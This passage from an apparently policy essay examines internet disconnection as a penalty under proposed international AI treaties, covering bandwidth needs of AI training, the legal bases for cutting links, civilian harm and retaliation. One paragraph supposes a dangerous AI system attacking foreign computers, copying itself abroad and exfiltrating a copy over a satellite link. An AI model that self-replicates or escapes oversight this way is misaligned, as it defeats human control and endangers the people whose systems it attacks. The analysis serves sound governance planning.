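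Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes how Stark acted before the sanctions took effect. Companies of this kind hold their own accounts and address blocks at RIPE NCC, so they can reassign the blocks quickly unless the registry intervenes. According to Badiei's *Sanctions and the Internet*, the Dutch foreign ministry decided in 2020 that IP addresses are economic resources, so RIPE NCC must freeze any that a sanctioned company holds. A freeze stops later transfers but comes too late if the company has already moved its addresses. Members of an AI agreement would do better to keep their target list secret until the day it takes effect, though that conflicts with the open deliberation that Woodcock and his co-signatories wanted.

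### What an AI programme would lose

Training a model in a domestic data centre needs almost no foreign connection. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but only with one another, inside the building. Disconnection affects the programme's activities across the border, some of which need little bandwidth. The table describes a case in which the state has lost every cable but keeps one satellite link of 100 megabits per second, about as fast as an ordinary home connection.

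| Activity | Data that must cross the border | Time on the satellite link |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading DeepSeek-V3 | 670 gigabytes | 15 hours |
| Importing 20 trillion fragments of training text | 80 terabytes | 74 days |
| Answering 100 million questions from foreign customers in text | 400 gigabytes a day | 9 hours of each day |
| One full exchange of weights between a domestic and a foreign site training a trillion-weight model | 2 terabytes | 44 hours |

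If a state's internet connections were cut, a traveller could still carry the published model on a portable drive and the training text on four large ones. Reduced capacity would hardly limit the state's foreign sales of text answers, because the answers are so short. Foreign providers could still refuse to connect their customers to the service, and banks could refuse the payments, which would probably hurt sales more. Disconnection would most affect training one model across several sites, because the sites exchange data constantly. A state would find it very hard to combine its own chips with rented ones abroad in a single training run.

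Engineers would also lose easy access to papers, shared code and colleagues. That would slow them down, but a government can store copies of public code and papers beforehand, and a few people with a satellite connection could keep downloading new ones.

Renting foreign chips is the activity most vulnerable to a cutoff, but it is less vulnerable than it seems, because an engineer needs only a low-bandwidth connection to start a training run on a rented cluster and monitor it. The state could keep renting unless it lost nearly every link or the owner of the chips refused its business.

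Suppose a small state owns 200 AI chips and rents 10,000 abroad, and each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second. With all of them, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over nine months. If its internet connections were cut, it would have only its own chips and would need about 40 years. That would make a project of that size impractical, but the state could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in under five months.

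Members' cloud companies can close an outside state's accounts without disconnecting its hospitals. Cutting the state's internet connections would restrict it further only if it rented computing power through an undetected front company or from a data centre in another outside state. In the second case, the two states might still be connected across a shared land border or through a friendly neighbour that refused to cut the link.

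Now suppose a large state owns a million such chips and rents 100,000 abroad. Losing the rented chips would lengthen the same run from about 63 hours to 69. A state of this size would also have its own carriers, cloud companies and software industry. China already filters its connections to the rest of the world, and Russia has been preparing since 2019 to run its part of the internet separately. If disconnected, such a state would lose foreign customers and some research, but the project that members feared would barely slow.

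Members might also disconnect an outside state if a dangerous AI system were already running there. If the system were attacking foreign computers or copying itself onto them, cutting the state's links would slow it while defenders repaired the damage, so even a partial cut that failed within days could be valuable. However, a capable system might already have copies abroad, and the satellite link in the table could send out another copy in less than a day.

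### Who may lawfully cut a connection

Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council require a "complete or partial interruption" of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The last phrase is broad enough to cover the internet, but any permanent member could veto such an order.

The UN Security Council appears never to have ordered a state's disconnection from the internet, and in two earlier sanctions cases it did not order cuts to older forms of communication either. After white-ruled Southern Rhodesia declared independence in 1965, some 24 countries cut their communications with it, but the Council never made this part of its mandatory sanctions, according to Brockman-Hawe's *Using Internet "Borders" to Coerce or Punish* (2007). In 1999 the Council said it would consider telecommunications measures against UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola. The expert report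 it wanted was not ready in time, and the sanctions ended in 2002 without any such measure. Brockman-Hawe suggests that the UN may have held off because it needed to be able to contact the rebels quickly to arrange rescues of its staff.

The Council would also need help from companies. In *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*, de Souza Dias (2021) writes that states may need to partner with technology companies to enforce military measures, because the core of the internet is under private control. She adds that the Council could address its demands directly to companies. Carriers in a country that opposed the order might still ignore those demands.

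States can close their own end of a link without the Council's permission. Article 35 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency to which nearly every state belongs, lets a member suspend international telecommunications if it immediately notifies the others through the Secretary-General. Egypt gave no notice when it cut its internet in 2011, but the *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, considers the suspension itself within Egypt's rights. Members of an AI agreement could together use Article 35 to suspend their links with the outside state.

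States that cut an outside state's connections would also have to consider other countries that rely on them. *Scenario 24* describes a state that cuts its own international traffic and takes a neighbour offline, including the neighbour's hospitals, banks and police. CCDCOE concludes that this would violate the neighbour's sovereignty because it interferes with government functions, though states disagree about how far sovereignty applies as a rule in such cases. The International Telecommunication Union's constitution also recognises the importance of not disrupting other countries' services, but doesn't impose a binding duty. Mongolia lies between Russia and China, so cutting off either one could disrupt Mongolia's connections too.

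Members that wanted to stay within the law would switch off equipment at their own landing stations rather than damage undersea cables. This would also make the measure easy to reverse. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to punish people who wilfully break undersea cables, and the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that customary law forbids a state to damage them in peacetime. The law is less clear in wartime. Britain and Germany cut each other's telegraph cables in 1914, but Opderbeck doubts that a cable carrying all kinds of civilian traffic counts as a properly limited military target today.

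Human rights law is the harder constraint. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Governments may restrict this freedom only when necessary for aims such as national security. A UN expert on free expression has reported that network shutdowns "invariably fail" that test, though he was describing shutdowns that governments impose on their own people.

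Whether a state owes the same duty to foreigners is less certain. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that a state has human rights duties abroad only where it physically controls the territory or the person. A minority thought control over someone's ability to exercise the right was enough, and CCDCOE agrees with them. People living in a member state would have a simpler claim against it. If Kenya blocked all traffic to an outside state, a Kenyan with relatives there would lose contact with them, and Kenya plainly has human rights duties to her.

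### Civilians, intelligence and retaliation

Sanctions that were not aimed at the internet have disrupted it. Badiei describes how Pakistan's largest fixed-line operator built cables towards Iran but never used them, because its equipment supplier would not allow its products to be used for any business with Iran. Sudan's national domain was nearly defunct by 2002, apparently because of sanctions. In 2010 the United States exempted personal communications from its sanctions on Iran, Cuba and Sudan, the year after Iranian protesters used the internet to show the world what was happening. Companies that fear penalties tend to cut off more than the law requires, so exempting hospitals and private messages might not protect them.

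Cutting off North Korea would harm civilians less than cutting off any other state. Brockman-Hawe argued in 2007 that few ordinary North Koreans could reach the global internet, so a cutoff would mainly hurt officials and favoured businesses and would hardly affect people who used only the domestic network. He still saw dangers for the government's opponents and for aid organisations. But a government that has kept its people offline has little to lose from a cutoff. North Korea's links also run through China and Russia, so cutting them would depend on those countries' consent.

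Disconnection would also make it harder for members to monitor the outside state's AI programme by intercepting messages or hearing from informants inside it. The *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that tapping a cable on the high seas violates no state's sovereignty, but members would learn nothing from tapping a cable that no longer carried traffic. Chips that report their location over the internet would also stop reporting. Members could lose warning of a forbidden training run while only delaying work that did not need the connection.

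The outside state could retaliate by cutting traffic that crosses its territory, blocking members' companies or attacking cables. According to Opderbeck, many observers suspected Russia when Baltic cables were damaged between 2023 and 2025, although those speaking for the ships involved denied malicious intent. Russian officials have publicly mused about destroying cables in response to Western sanctions. In September 2025, a dragged anchor damaged four cable systems in the Red Sea and disrupted service in the Middle East. A state with a navy could do more damage deliberately, and small island members with one or two cables would suffer first.

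Over time, the attempt could divide the internet. A country that lost its top-level domain would probably set up its own root directory within days, since this is technically easy. Other countries that feared the same treatment might adopt that directory or build their own in advance. The same domain name could then lead to different websites in different countries. Members would lose their influence over the shared system, much as countries that ban chip exports can lose influence when the target builds its own factories. Outside states would also have a second network on which to trade models and computing power.

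### Disconnection in the AI treaty proposals

Neither MIRI's draft agreement nor the middle-power proposal from Conjecture and ControlAI names internet disconnection as a penalty. The MIRI draft would allow cyber operations to sabotage a forbidden project, and these might include attacks on the project's network links. The middle-power proposal's final step is to cut a state off from members' economies, which would presumably end much of its internet traffic with them. Under either plan, members would have to decide during a crisis which connections to cut and whom to spare.

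A treaty could settle this beforehand by limiting disconnection to the forbidden project and its known suppliers. Members' cloud companies would close the accounts, and their carriers would block the listed addresses for a fixed period that members could renew. The treaty would protect hospitals, personal messages and aid agencies, require notice to the International Telecommunication Union, and name a court or panel that could quickly remove anyone listed by mistake. Some targets would evade these blocks, as Stark's transfers show, but the blocks would still make it harder for a small state to rent foreign chips, and would do much less harm than isolating everyone who lives there.
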